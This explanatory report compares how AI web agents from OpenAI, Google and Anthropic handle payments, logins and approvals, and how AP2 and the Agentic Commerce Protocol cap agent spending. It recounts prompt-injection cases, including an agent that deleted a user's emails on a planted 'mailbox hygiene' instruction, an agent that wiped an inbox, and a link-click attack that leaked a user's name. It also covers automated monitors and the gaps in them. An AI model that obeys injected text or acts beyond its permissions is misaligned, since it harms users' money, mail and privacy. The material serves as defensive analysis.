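Hugging Face researchers Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) similarly observe in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that an agent connected to a bank account to make buying things easier could also drain the account. An agent that operates websites like a person can also use a stored card without setting off any warning, because its purchases look like the user's own.

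Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, an encrypted messaging service run by a nonprofit, makes the broadest version of the argument about access. Her main concern is agents that companies build into a phone's or computer's operating system, where they can reach every app. Such an agent would need a user's Signal contacts and messages, and "that access is an attack vector", she told Nolan (2025) in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*.

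Whittaker still held this view in 2026. In January she said that an agent with root access, meaning full control of a device, "can be hijacked" (The Star, *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says*, 2026). In June she responded to a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that Copilot would be able to do a family's Christmas shopping by following its group chats to learn what each person wanted. She said it would need her credit card, browser, Signal messages, home address and calendar, and the ability to message her siblings on her behalf (The Next Web, *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*). She said this would be "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal.

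Solving prompt injection would address Willison's main worry but leave much of Whittaker's. Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but an agent on one of them reads it after the app has decrypted it. The agent's operator may then hold a record of the user's life that hackers and governments would want. The agent would also read the messages of the siblings in Suleyman's example, whether or not they had agreed to it.

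Meta, whose messaging apps compete with Signal, replies that its AI features start only when a user chooses them, and that its assistant can't read messages unless somebody sends them to it. This is a good answer for an assistant that summarises one message on request, but not for Suleyman's shopper, which has to follow the conversation to be useful. Signal has an interest here too, since privacy is the main reason people choose it, though privacy is also what she is asking users to protect.

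### From risk to refusal

Even if all of this is right, it establishes only that access is risky. The case for withholding it also depends on the possible loss being too great to accept. David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He suggests estimating that risk by imagining that the attacker has direct control of the agent's tools. By that test, the risk might be acceptable for a shopping account with a £20 gift balance but probably not for a current account with a salary in it.

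He also passes on a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. In the Lisbon booking, the agent reads the conference organiser's email and then several travel sites. Neither the organiser nor the sites have the right to spend the user's money, so from then on the agent shouldn't have it either. The rule permits some payments, but a web agent reads outsiders' text at almost every step, so in practice it would rarely be allowed to pay. A developer could still make payments possible by having one program read the pages and a separate one, which never sees them, make the payment. David C favours designs that use ordinary code to constrain what a system can do, so his position is less absolute than Willison's original one. His organisation co-signed the six-agency guidance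 in May 2026, including its line about limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

Willison's view has also shifted. He no longer seems to think agents are useless until somebody solves prompt injection, but he still wants the dangerous permissions removed. In December 2025 he signed in to Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, and asked Claude's browser extension to find a setting he had forgotten. He called the experience very positive, though he had watched the agent closely and remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents in general. By August 2026 he was looking for productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

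Willison's success with Cloudflare is a small example of what users would lose under the strict position. An agent without the login couldn't have found the setting, and most of what people want from an assistant involves an account of some kind. Willison has conceded from the beginning that there is real demand for such agents. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025), he said he hated being the person who tells everyone to stop.

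The loss of usefulness counts against restricting agents' access, but it doesn't make an attack any less likely or harmful. How much people would lose depends on the task and the person. Bhargava gets good results from agents that research printers and shoes, which needs no login. The traveller to Lisbon would lose a few minutes typing in her own details, while someone whose disability makes web forms difficult would lose much more. Whittaker thinks most consumers would lose very little and calls the benefits "yawn-inducing conveniences", but she doesn't measure them, and people who pay for these products presumably disagree.

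It may also be possible to cut the risk without withholding private data. Willison, one of the strict position's best-known supporters, wrote in June 2026 that the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove, without making a system far less useful, is the route by which data gets out. He was praising Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing requests by fixed rules. With that route closed, an assistant could keep some private data that would still be hard to steal. This helps less with payments, which the trifecta doesn't cover.

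### Blocking agents across an organisation

In its December 2025 report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, Gartner told companies' security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Besides prompt injection, Gartner's concerns included stolen credentials, mistakes from faulty reasoning, expensive wrong purchases, and employees who tell the browser to complete their security training for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. An agent could make a wrong purchase without any attacker, so a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would remove only some of Gartner's objections.

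The advice was provisional, as the title indicates, and Gartner meant it to last until companies could manage the risks. The firm doesn't appear to have withdrawn or renewed it in 2026. Gartner sells advice to the executives it was addressing, and it would lose little by urging caution if the products turned out to be safe. Its reasoning is therefore worth checking, but it is mostly the same as that of people with nothing to sell.

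A common objection is that bans don't work. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called Gartner's ban futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. A stronger objection is that people who can't use a product with safeguards will choose one without them. OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's own computer, makes this plausible. Krebs on Security (2026) described its rapid adoption after its release in November 2025, and Goldman (2026) wrote that it had attracted a devoted following while showing how reckless agents could get.

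At the Mobile World Congress in March, the researcher Kate Crawford said that OpenClaw had deleted the entire inbox of Meta's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026). Crawford suggested that if a specialist had trouble with it, everyone should be asking how to delegate to agents in a trusted way. The incident is an argument against giving such tools access to a mailbox, and a sign that even people who know the risks will do so.

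OpenClaw's popularity is weaker evidence than it looks for the reply that bans drive people to less safe agents. It spread when anyone could use Atlas or Comet, so not all of its users came because a ban kept them from safer products. Many seem to have wanted an agent with broad access and fewer restrictions. In any case, the reply concerns what an employer or a government can enforce, and it gives an individual no reason to hand over a bank login.

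### Autonomy as the thing to withhold

Mitchell and colleagues want to withhold full autonomy from agents, rather than access to payments and sensitive data, although they are often grouped with the strict camp and their paper's title invites this. They rank agents on five levels by how much the model controls. At the highest level, full autonomy, the model writes and runs its own code beyond limits that people have set. At the level below, people decide which functions exist, and the model decides which to use, when and how. A shopping agent that can only click, type and submit forms belongs on the lower level, even if it pays without asking. Mitchell and colleagues would be uneasy about it, because they argue that risks to people rise with every increase in the control a user gives up, but they only say that fully autonomous agents should not be built.

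The boundary has become harder to draw since the paper appeared in February 2025. When Willison asked Claude a year later to add percentages to a chart on a public website, Claude wrote its own JavaScript and ran it in the page. Whether that counts as code "beyond predefined constraints" depends on what the constraints are, and they are fairly loose in a browser.

Mitchell and colleagues don't appear to have restated their argument in 2026. They were arguing for limits on a technology that their employer, Hugging Face, stood to gain from, since it distributes AI models and tools for building agents. They recommend semi-autonomous systems in which people can still say no, especially when the stakes are high. A user could follow this recommendation by giving an agent her card and requiring her approval for each purchase. Willison's advice on irreversible damage would discourage this arrangement,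 while the labs have made it central to their own products.

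## The case for asking the user first, and the labs' product rules

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell agents that can work inside their users' accounts, so none accepts the strict position. They hold that an agent can use an account safely enough if its access is narrow and a person approves each consequential action. The approval is usually a confirmation, in which the agent pauses, shows the user what it is about to do and waits for an answer.

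When OpenAI released Operator, an early web agent, it sorted tasks in the *Operator System Card* by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. In its example, an agent asked to buy shoes searches for them, goes to the shop's checkout and pays, and only paying can leave the user with the wrong pair. OpenAI therefore required Operator to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It barred tasks it considered too risky even with approval, such as buying and selling stocks.

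Confirmations help against both mistakes and attacks. If the agent in the Lisbon booking misreads the conference dates, the user can notice the wrong week before she pays. If a hostile page has sent the agent to a fake airline, she might notice that too. She also keeps most of what she would lose under the strict position, since the agent can search her mailbox and compare fares without interrupting her.

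But a confirmation does nothing about what the agent has already read. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude extracted a user's name through a series of clicks on ordinary links, and no sensible product would ask for approval before each click. The case for asking first therefore depends on also limiting what the agent can access, which is the other half of the labs' position. The companies have made very different choices about both.

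### Who completes the purchase

The three companies differ most over payment. Under their published rules in late 2026, OpenAI's agent pays after asking the user, Google's may leave the last step to the user, and Anthropic's doesn't buy anything.

OpenAI's current web agent, the cloud browser, runs on a remote computer as part of ChatGPT Work, a service for longer tasks. According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks in the chat before it pays for something or confirms a booking. The same rule covers anything else that is hard to reverse or that commits the user in the real world, for example financially, legally or through an account.

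OpenAI has a more detailed rule for the browser built into its desktop app. *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, from September 2026, requires confirmation for purchases, messages, deletions, changes to account permissions and the sharing of personal information. ChatGPT explains what sensitive information it will send, to whom and why, and asks for confirmation immediately before sending it, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. The timing matters because a user who agreed to "book a hotel" twenty minutes earlier may not have known which site would receive her passport number.

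OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) described a model trained to refuse outright to transfer money between accounts, gamble or buy regulated goods. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its help pages for the cloud browser and the desktop browser mention none of these refusals. The cloud browser's page warns only in general terms that ChatGPT may restrict an action. OpenAI may have kept the refusals in its newer models, but a user can't tell from the published rules whether ChatGPT would send rent to her landlord.

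Google's agent in Chrome is called auto browse. In August 2026, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* said that Gemini may ask the user to take over to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. When Google announced the feature, 9to5Google reported that users had to press the "buy" button themselves.

Handing the last step to the user has an advantage over asking her to confirm in the chat, because she sees the seller, the price and the contents of the basket on the shop's own page rather than in the agent's account of them. An account of that kind misled the finance employee in OWASP's example. A user who takes over can still be fooled by a convincing fake shop.

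Google doesn't guarantee this handover and warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission. The rule for its newer assistant, Gemini Spark, seems a little looser. Spark can work through the user's Chrome, and Android Authority reported that it pauses for confirmation before paying. Google also has a separate service, agentic checkout, in which an agent completes purchases through Google Pay. Its caution about auto browse therefore applies to an agent working on the open web and doesn't extend to every agent that pays.

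Anthropic has become stricter about purchases. In August 2025, it began testing Claude for Chrome with 1,000 subscribers. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* said Claude would ask the user before publishing something, making a purchase or sharing personal data. By November 2026, the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* barred the agent from making purchases or other financial transactions, creating accounts, or handling sensitive card or identity data. No setting lifts these bans. Anthropic says they protect the user but doesn't explain why asking was no longer enough.

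Over the same period, Anthropic relaxed its rule on financial websites. The pilot blocked these sites, but in November 2026 Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* said that Claude asks for permission before opening them. So a user can let Claude read her bank statement but can't let it buy a train ticket. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts, but leaves the choice to the user.

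The ban applies only to Claude in Chrome, whether the user starts it from the browser's side panel, from Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) or from Claude Code (its coding agent). The permissions guide sets no rules for agents that other companies build on Claude through Anthropic's API, which gives developers access to its models. A user of another company's shopping agent therefore can't assume that the ban applies just because the agent runs on Claude.

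OpenAI leaves this choice to developers more openly. When it released GPT-5.4, it let them set their own confirmation policies based on how much risk they would accept, IT Brief UK reported. ChatGPT's requests for confirmation before it pays are thus partly a product feature, so an agent that another firm builds on the same model may behave differently.

### Logins and saved passwords

The logged-out mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser came closest to offering the strict position as a setting. When Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended this mode for any task that didn't need an account. In a post that Willison reproduced, he said signed-in mode was best for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". He considered it generally safer to have the agent add ingredients to a shopping cart than to tell it to review a mailbox and take whatever action was needed.

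The advice about scope is sound. An agent asked to add flour and eggs to a basket has no reason to open a settings page, so an attacker's instruction to do so stands out. If the task is to deal with everything in a mailbox, almost any action looks like part of the job. The advice about trusted sites is less useful, because a trustworthy site can still be full of text from strangers, such as the Reddit comment containing the instructions that misled Comet.

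Willison called logged-out mode "very smart" but disliked leaving the choice of mode to users. He thought it unfair to expect almost anyone to make such security decisions. The user would have to know which sites contain text written by other people and what an attacker could do with her accounts.

Logged-out mode disappeared when OpenAI retired Atlas. OpenAI confirms in *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* that the browser no longer receives updates, and in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* it told users to save their important pages before 9 August 2026. In November, OpenAI still recommended logged-out mode in Atlas on its prompt injection page, months after people could last use it.

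The cloud browser that replaced it began with a much stricter rule. In July 2026, the first version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* restricted the agent to public pages. The agent couldn't sign in to websites, use a password manager or complete payments, and the task stopped if a site required any of these. OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck. By November the agent could also make payments with the user's approval, so OpenAI had moved from close to the strict position to the usual one in about four months.

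The cloud browser still starts with less access than Atlas did in signed-in mode. It has its own cookies and can't use the accounts, open tabs or saved passwords in the browser on the user's computer. If a task needs an account, ChatGPT pauses and shows a secure sign-in form. A second model first checks the request for signs of phishing. What the user types goes directly to the cloud browser, and the model that runs the task never receives it.

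The form protects her password but not her account. After she signs in, ChatGPT works in the signed-in session, which stays open for later tasks until it expires or she clears it. Suppose she signs in to her utility account on Monday to compare tariffs, then asks the agent on Thursday to find a plumber. It reads strangers' pages with her utility account still open, although the new task doesn't need it. Under least privilege, the session would have ended on Monday. She can end it herself by clearing the site's data in the settings, but then she has to sign in again next time.

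Google takes the opposite default by letting auto browse work in the user's own copy of Chrome, where it can open every site she is signed in to. With her permission, Google Password Manager can also sign it in to other sites without showing Gemini the password. Gemini chooses which sites to use, and Google warns that Gemini may share her personal information with them. Gemini shows her a plan before it starts, so she can object.

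Claude in Chrome also works in the user's browser, and its screenshots of the tabs it uses become part of the conversation. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. This is close to Willison's advice, but Anthropic presents it as an option for a product that has broader access by default. For sites that need a login, the password manager 1Password can fill in passwords and one-time codes without Claude seeing them. Claude could still see a code that arrives by email while it is working in the mailbox.

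OpenAI also has products at this end of the range. Its coding agent, Codex, can use a person's signed-in Chrome through an extension. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, from June 2026, states that Codex asks before using each new website, though the user can turn these questions off, a setting OpenAI marks "Elevated Risk". Codex must ask every time before accessing the browser's history, and the user cannot approve this permanently. The desktop app's own browser is somewhere between the two. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes separate sign-ins, with support for autofill and password management.

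Users can easily confuse approving a site with approving what the agent does there. In OpenAI's cloud browser, permission to use a site doesn't cover payments or bookings on it. A user can let the agent visit an airline's site freely and still expect it to ask before buying a ticket.

### Whether anyone has to watch

For a while, OpenAI also required users to supervise the agent on sensitive sites. It introduced watch mode with Operator and kept it for ChatGPT agent. When the agent was signed in to an account such as email or banking, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Atlas had a version that paused the agent when the user moved away from the tab.

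Willison compared watch mode to a car that steers itself but makes the driver keep both hands on the wheel. He thought it sounded reasonable and tried it on GitHub and an online banking site the day after OpenAI launched Atlas. Watch mode didn't start on either site, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application. Two sites on one day are a small test, but a bank is the obvious case for watch mode, and a safeguard that starts only when the product recognises a sensitive site offers little protection if it misses one.

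OpenAI's page for the cloud browser doesn't mention watch mode, and the product is designed to run unattended. A user can start a task and close her computer while ChatGPT works. It stops when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

There is a good reason for the change, since an agent that works only while its user watches saves her some typing but very little time. But when she stops watching, she loses the chance to notice trouble between confirmations. If the agent started opening messages unrelated to the conference in Lisbon, a user at her screen might stop it, but one who had gone to lunch would learn of it from the record of the task, if at all.

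Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" in auto browse. Yet Spark may switch to a remote browser if the user turns off her device before a task is finished. That browser stops at a sign-in page until she takes over, which limits what it can do alone. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* advises people not to schedule tasks they consider sensitive, because they may be unable to stop a mistake while offline. It also tells them to type payment and sign-in details into the web page, never into the task thread. This advice is sensible, but it depends on users recognising in advance which tasks are sensitive.

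### Anthropic's three modes

The companies also disagree about actions that matter less than a purchase, such as sending a message or submitting a form. Anthropic lets the user choose how much Claude should ask:

- **Manually approve:** Claude asks the user before it acts.
- **Automatically approve:** software reviews each action in place of the user, and either lets it through, blocks it or refers it to her.
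- **Skip all approvals:** Claude neither asks nor has its actions checked automatically.

"Manually approve" works differently in the older and newer side panels. In the older panel, Claude proposes a plan listing the websites it wants to use. Once the user accepts the plan, Claude works within it and asks again only about sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. In the newer panel, which runs as a Cowork session, Claude doesn't propose a plan and asks before each action, although the user can approve everything on one website at once.

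"Automatically approve" is the default in the Cowork panel. Under this setting, software checks for signs that Claude is leaking data or following a planted instruction. If the software blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step. People disagree about whether software is a better judge than a person who has already clicked "allow" many times, and Anthropic advises users to pay closer attention when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

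In all three modes, Claude needs the user's explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations (as when a site asks to connect another app), enter potentially sensitive information into a website, or delete anything permanently. Sending an email is neither on this list nor banned, so under the default setting Claude can send one without asking if the email passes the automatic review.

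OpenAI and Google both want the user to approve messages before they are sent. Under that rule, the user should see the resignation letter from OpenAI's own attack software before it reaches the chief executive. With Claude on its default setting, she would be relying on the automatic review to detect that she had asked for an out-of-office reply and got a resignation letter. That should be easy to detect, since the letter has so little to do with the request. A planted instruction to copy an extra person into a genuine reply would be harder.

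Google requires approval for more things than the other two. Besides messages, Gemini is meant to get approval before it starts a task, changes the user's data, submits a web form, schedules an event or opens a site with very sensitive financial or health data. Forms alone would produce a lot of questions, since many web tasks involve submitting one. Asking more often gives users more chances to catch a mistake, but it also makes them more likely to stop reading the questions.

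### The rules side by side

The table lists the published rules for four web agents. "Confirmed" means the agent asks the user before taking the step, and "handed over" means it may ask the user to do the step themselves.

| | ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | ChatGPT desktop browser, July–September 2026 | Claude in Chrome, November 2026 | Gemini in Chrome, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
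| **Buy something** | Confirmed | Confirmed | Blocked | Handed over |
| **Transfer money** | Not stated | Not stated | Blocked | Handed over |
| **Enter card data** | Not stated | Confirmed, as sensitive information | Blocked | Not stated |
| **Use saved passwords** | Blocked for those on the user's device; she signs in through a secure form | Not stated for the agent, though the browser has a password manager | Allowed through 1Password | Confirmed, through Google Password Manager |
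| **Send an email** | Not named; confirmed if hard to reverse | Confirmed | Depends on the mode | Confirmed |
| **Create an account** | Not named; confirmed if it creates an account commitment | Not stated | Blocked | Handed over |

Anthropic's two pages are not quite consistent about personal data. The permissions guide lets Claude enter potentially sensitive information with the user's approval, while the safety page lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude may not do. Together they probably mean that card numbers and identity documents are off limits, but that Claude may enter something like a phone number after asking.

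In the Lisbon booking, Claude could find the dates in the organiser's email and compare fares, and the user would do the rest. Gemini could probably also fill in her passport details, asking before it submitted the form, and then give her the page so that she could pay. ChatGPT's cloud browser could go all the way to the payment and ask for her approval in the chat. OpenAI tells users never to paste payment details into the conversation, so she would have to take over the browser and type her card number, or use an airline account that already had it.

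All three arrangements are meant to give her a final check before any money moves, but they protect her passport number less evenly. If the cheapest fare is on a fraudulent site, Claude shouldn't enter the number there even if she tells it to. ChatGPT and Gemini ask her first, so her protection depends on correctly judging a site she may never have seen before.

### Limits in software and limits in the model

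Ordinary software enforces some published rules whatever the model decides, even if a hostile page has fooled the model. Other rules depend on the model's training, which only makes the right behaviour likely. The companies' help pages often include both kinds in the same list.

Google has been the most open about which of its protections are fixed rules. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Chrome checks sites against a fixed list of sensitive ones and asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site. The password manager keeps stored passwords away from the model. Chrome also limits web addresses generated by the model to known public ones. Paul got around an Anthropic rule that had a similar purpose, so fixed rules can still have gaps.

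The rule on payments is less strict. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message, and he describes the checks behind such pauses as a mixture of fixed rules and models. A browser can recognise a bank by its address, but it's much harder to write a rule that recognises every "buy" button on the web, some of which are labelled "continue".

Chrome has two further defences that combine software with a model's judgement. One is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's request. It sees a short description of the action and none of the raw text from the page, so an attacker can't plant instructions for it directly, but it also has less information about what is happening.

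The other defence limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites that the agent can only read and a second list of sites where it can also click and type. A hijacked agent could then send the contents of a mailbox only to a site on the second list. This partly restores the separation between sites that Roesner and Kohlbrenner found weak in browsers with agents. Parker says the first version was simpler and had only the second list. Software can enforce such a list, but Chrome uses a variant of the critic to decide whether new sites belong on it, and a fake airline site that turned up in a search for fares might well look relevant.

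OpenAI's limits of the first kind include the cloud browser's separate cookies, its secure sign-in form and Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode as deterministic. When OpenAI introduced it, the mode was for organisations, and their administrators could switch it on.

OpenAI relied largely on training to make ChatGPT agent ask for confirmation and refuse certain tasks, and the agent did not always follow the company's rules. In OpenAI's tests, it refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, 89% of the time, down from 98% for an earlier version of Operator built on the model o3. It did ask for confirmation before every payment in the tests. OpenAI has since retired both products.

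It is harder to tell what enforces Anthropic's ban on purchases. The permissions guide says that some actions are blocked in every mode, but also that nothing checks Claude's actions automatically when the user skips approvals. If both are true, the ban in that mode depends either on Claude's training and instructions or on a fixed block that Anthropic hasn't described. But the safety page says that a classifier, a model that sorts safe actions from risky ones, checks every action before it runs. A simple software rule can't enforce one item on the list of banned actions, completing "instructions from emails or web content", because nobody knows how to guarantee protection against prompt injection.

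In one attack that Anthropic tested in 2025, a malicious email asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking her. Anthropic's new defences stopped this attack, but the case illustrates why the six agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

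A user can turn some of these soft rules into harder ones by controlling what the agent can reach. If the agent's browser profile has no stored cards and no shop accounts with saved cards, the agent has nothing to pay with, whatever it has been told. Anthropic's advice to keep a separate profile already covers banks, and extending it to shops would take the user a few minutes. She would then have to type in her card number for each purchase, which Anthropic's ban already requires.

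## The case for letting agents pay within preset limits

Under the third position, the user sets limits in advance and then lets the agent pay alone, while software outside the model refuses any purchase that exceeds those limits. Supporters argue that approving every action doesn't scale, because people would have to answer more questions as they gave agents more work. Some purchases also come up when nobody is available to approve them. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and buying two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000.

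Google launched AP2, a shared set of technical rules for such purchases, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express, PayPal and Etsy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a rival set of rules, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Google and OpenAI therefore support preset limits as well as the pauses in their browser agents.

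Most of these companies would profit if agents made more purchases. Payment firms earn fees on purchases, and Google and OpenAI want people to shop through their products. Worldline, a payment processor, tells merchants that preparing early for AP2 is a strategic advantage. PayPal warns that without a common standard, merchants and banks would face more fraud and more confusion about who is accountable. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that agents should make payments, only that they should follow a standard if they do. Some researchers who study authorization, or how systems decide what a program may do, also favour limits that software enforces, and they have less obvious commercial reasons to do so.

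AP2's designers share the strict camp's main premise that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, and they treat every language model in the system as a potential attacker. Willison concludes from this premise that users should keep dangerous permissions away from agents, but AP2's designers think an agent can hold a permission to pay if other parties check each use of it.

### Signed mandates in AP2

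A payment mandate is a signed record of what an agent may buy, up to what amount and until when, which the payment system can check. When the user won't be present for the purchase, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and its accompanying examples set out roughly these steps:

1. The agent works out what the user wants and drafts limits on the items, sellers and price.
2. A "trusted surface" shows her the draft. This is a screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved. She proves her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the limits.
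3. She leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
4. The agent writes a second mandate for this particular basket and signs it with its own digital key. The user's limits name that key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without it.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds her card, checks the purchase against her limits and may pass the mandate to the card network. If everything matches, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
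6. The agent gives the token to the merchant, which checks the basket against her limits on items and sellers.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment, if the card's issuer approves it.

Each mandate has two linked parts. The merchant receives the part about the goods, and the credential provider, card network and processor receive the part about the payment. The wallet therefore doesn't need details of what the customer is buying.

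The sample mandate in AP2's documentation lets an agent buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop for up to $200, and expires after an hour. In the sample, the agent finds them for $199 and buys them. If the agent tries to pay a different shop or spend $201, the credential provider should refuse to release a token. The merchant should refuse a basket with an extra pair of socks. The agent then receives a signed receipt stating the error.

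All these checks must run in ordinary code, even if the merchant or wallet also uses a language model. A checker must refuse any purchase whose limits it can't interpret. Even after a user signs a loose mandate, the checker can ask her to approve the actual basket, and so can a merchant that finds her request too vague.

AP2 also covers purchases made with the user present, in which she signs for the actual basket. The roadmap for AP2's first version covered only these purchases. Used this way, the protocol fits the ask-first position and improves on it, because the user approves the merchant's signed record of the basket and relies less on the agent's description.

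The signature is weaker evidence of her consent than it may seem. AP2 allows a credential on the user's side to sign, but the company that provides the agent can also sign with its own key after she agrees on its screen. In the second case, the merchant relies on the company's word that she agreed. AP2 requires the company to keep this key out of the agent's reach, but if it failed to, an attacker who controlled the agent could sign new limits.

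### A token for one purchase

The Agentic Commerce Protocol is simpler. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* described a single-use payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry date. Worldpay, a payment processor, describes the steps. The agent opens a checkout session with the merchant and learns which processor the merchant uses. The agent's platform sends that processor the card details and the spending limit, and receives a reference to the stored payment. The platform passes the reference to the merchant, which uses it to charge the card through the processor.

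The sample request on the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* page creates a token for one payment of up to $100, to one merchant, for one checkout session, until a stated time. The payment processor Adyen requires the same kinds of limits. An attacker who stole the token couldn't spend it at another shop, and the merchant couldn't use it again next month. The processor enforces these limits, so they hold even if a hostile page has completely fooled the model.

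The sample request has no user signature. OpenAI describes the token as covering a purchase the user has approved, but the processor can check only the limits it receives and has to trust the platform that the user approved the purchase. The protocol's payment rules therefore strengthen the ask-first position and don't, by themselves, provide for an agent that buys things without asking the user each time.

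Worldpay's version also doesn't support 3-D Secure, the system through which a bank can ask a cardholder to confirm an online payment. AP2 allows the bank, the merchant or others to ask for confirmation, which the user gives on a trusted screen. This step would interrupt an unattended purchase, but it could also prevent fraud.

| | AP2, user absent | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **What the user does** | Signs limits, or lets the agent's provider sign after she agrees | Approves a purchase |
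| **What the agent or its platform holds** | The signed limits, the agent's key and later a token | A token or reference for one checkout |
| **What the merchant checks** | Its own signed basket, and the limits on items and sellers | The order; its processor checks the token |
| **What the payment side checks** | Payee, amount, expiry and any other payment limits | Merchant, session, amount and expiry |
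| **Where a bad purchase fails** | At the wallet, the merchant, the processor or the card issuer | At the processor or the card issuer |

Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes in 2025, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both give the agent a restricted token instead of the card number. It is uncertain how far either supported purchases with no user present by late 2026. AP2's documentation includes sample code for an unattended card purchase, but that doesn't show that ordinary shops and banks accept such purchases.

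### A $300 mandate for the flight

Suppose the traveller to Lisbon signs a mandate that lets her agent pay one named airline up to $300 within 24 hours. She wanted the agent to compare fares, but this mandate requires her to choose the airline first. She could sign it after the agent has compared fares in a browser with no accounts and found the cheapest airline. AP2 would also let her list several acceptable airlines, which would let the agent compare their fares but give it more places to spend her money if it were fooled.

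If the agent can make only one payment, the most she can lose through the mandate is $300. She would lose all of it if the agent bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. If it paid $300 for a suitable ticket when another was available for $180, she would lose $120. A malicious web page might also cause the agent to book a seat in someone else's name. AP2 defines no limit covering the passenger's name, so that ticket could pass every check and cost her $300.

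The figure depends on the mandate working only once. AP2's amount limit applies to each payment, so the calculation is:

**Worst loss = the smaller of (number of payments accepted × limit per payment) and the total budget, if there is one.**

With no total budget, three accepted payments would cost her $900. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse a mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. But this rule applies to the agent's own software, and the protocol allows wallets, networks and processors to reject duplicates without requiring them to. AP2's designers suggest having ordinary code control the agent's signing key, so that a misled model can't sign three purchases at once. Adding AP2's separate budget limit, set at $300, is more reliable. Whoever checks that limit must add up earlier payments and refuse any new payment that would exceed it, so the worst loss is $300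 again.

(The documentation defines the limit per payment in cents, but one of its examples reads "100.50", which looks like dollars. A developer who confused the two could set a limit a hundred times too high.)

The 24-hour expiry prevents an attacker from using the mandate after the first day and a forgotten task from leading to a ticket purchase next month, but it doesn't reduce any of these sums. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time for the job.

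All of this assumes the mandate is the agent's only way to pay. If the agent works in a browser with a saved card, or in a shop account that has one, it can use an ordinary checkout that doesn't require a mandate, and she could lose as much as the card allows. To be protected by the mandate, she would still need a browser profile with no saved cards and no signed-in shop accounts that have them.

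### The passport number has no cap

To book the flight, the agent has to give the airline her name, date of birth and passport number. AP2 limits who gets paid, for what, how much and when, but none of its defined limits covers personal data. It does keep card details away from agents that don't need them, and it lets the agent show each merchant only the relevant part of her instructions, so an airline doesn't have to learn which other airlines she would have accepted. Neither protection covers the personal details the agent enters in a booking form.

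The spending limit in the Agentic Commerce Protocol also restricts only what the recipient can charge. A sample request in the *Agentic Commerce Protocol* reference from Checkout.com, a payment processor, includes the cardholder's name and street address along with a $100 limit, which has no effect on what the recipient can do with the address.

The table shows what the $300 mandate does in several cases, assuming the mandate works only once and the agent has no other way to pay.

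| What goes wrong | Most money she can lose | Personal data she can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses old conference dates | $300 | Nothing beyond what the airline needed |
| A page steers it from a $180 fare to a $300 one | $120 | Nothing beyond what the airline needed |
| A page tells it to pay a different company | $0, because the wallet refuses | Whatever it entered before trying to pay |
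| A fake travel site asks for passport details before showing a price | $0 | Her name, date of birth and passport number |

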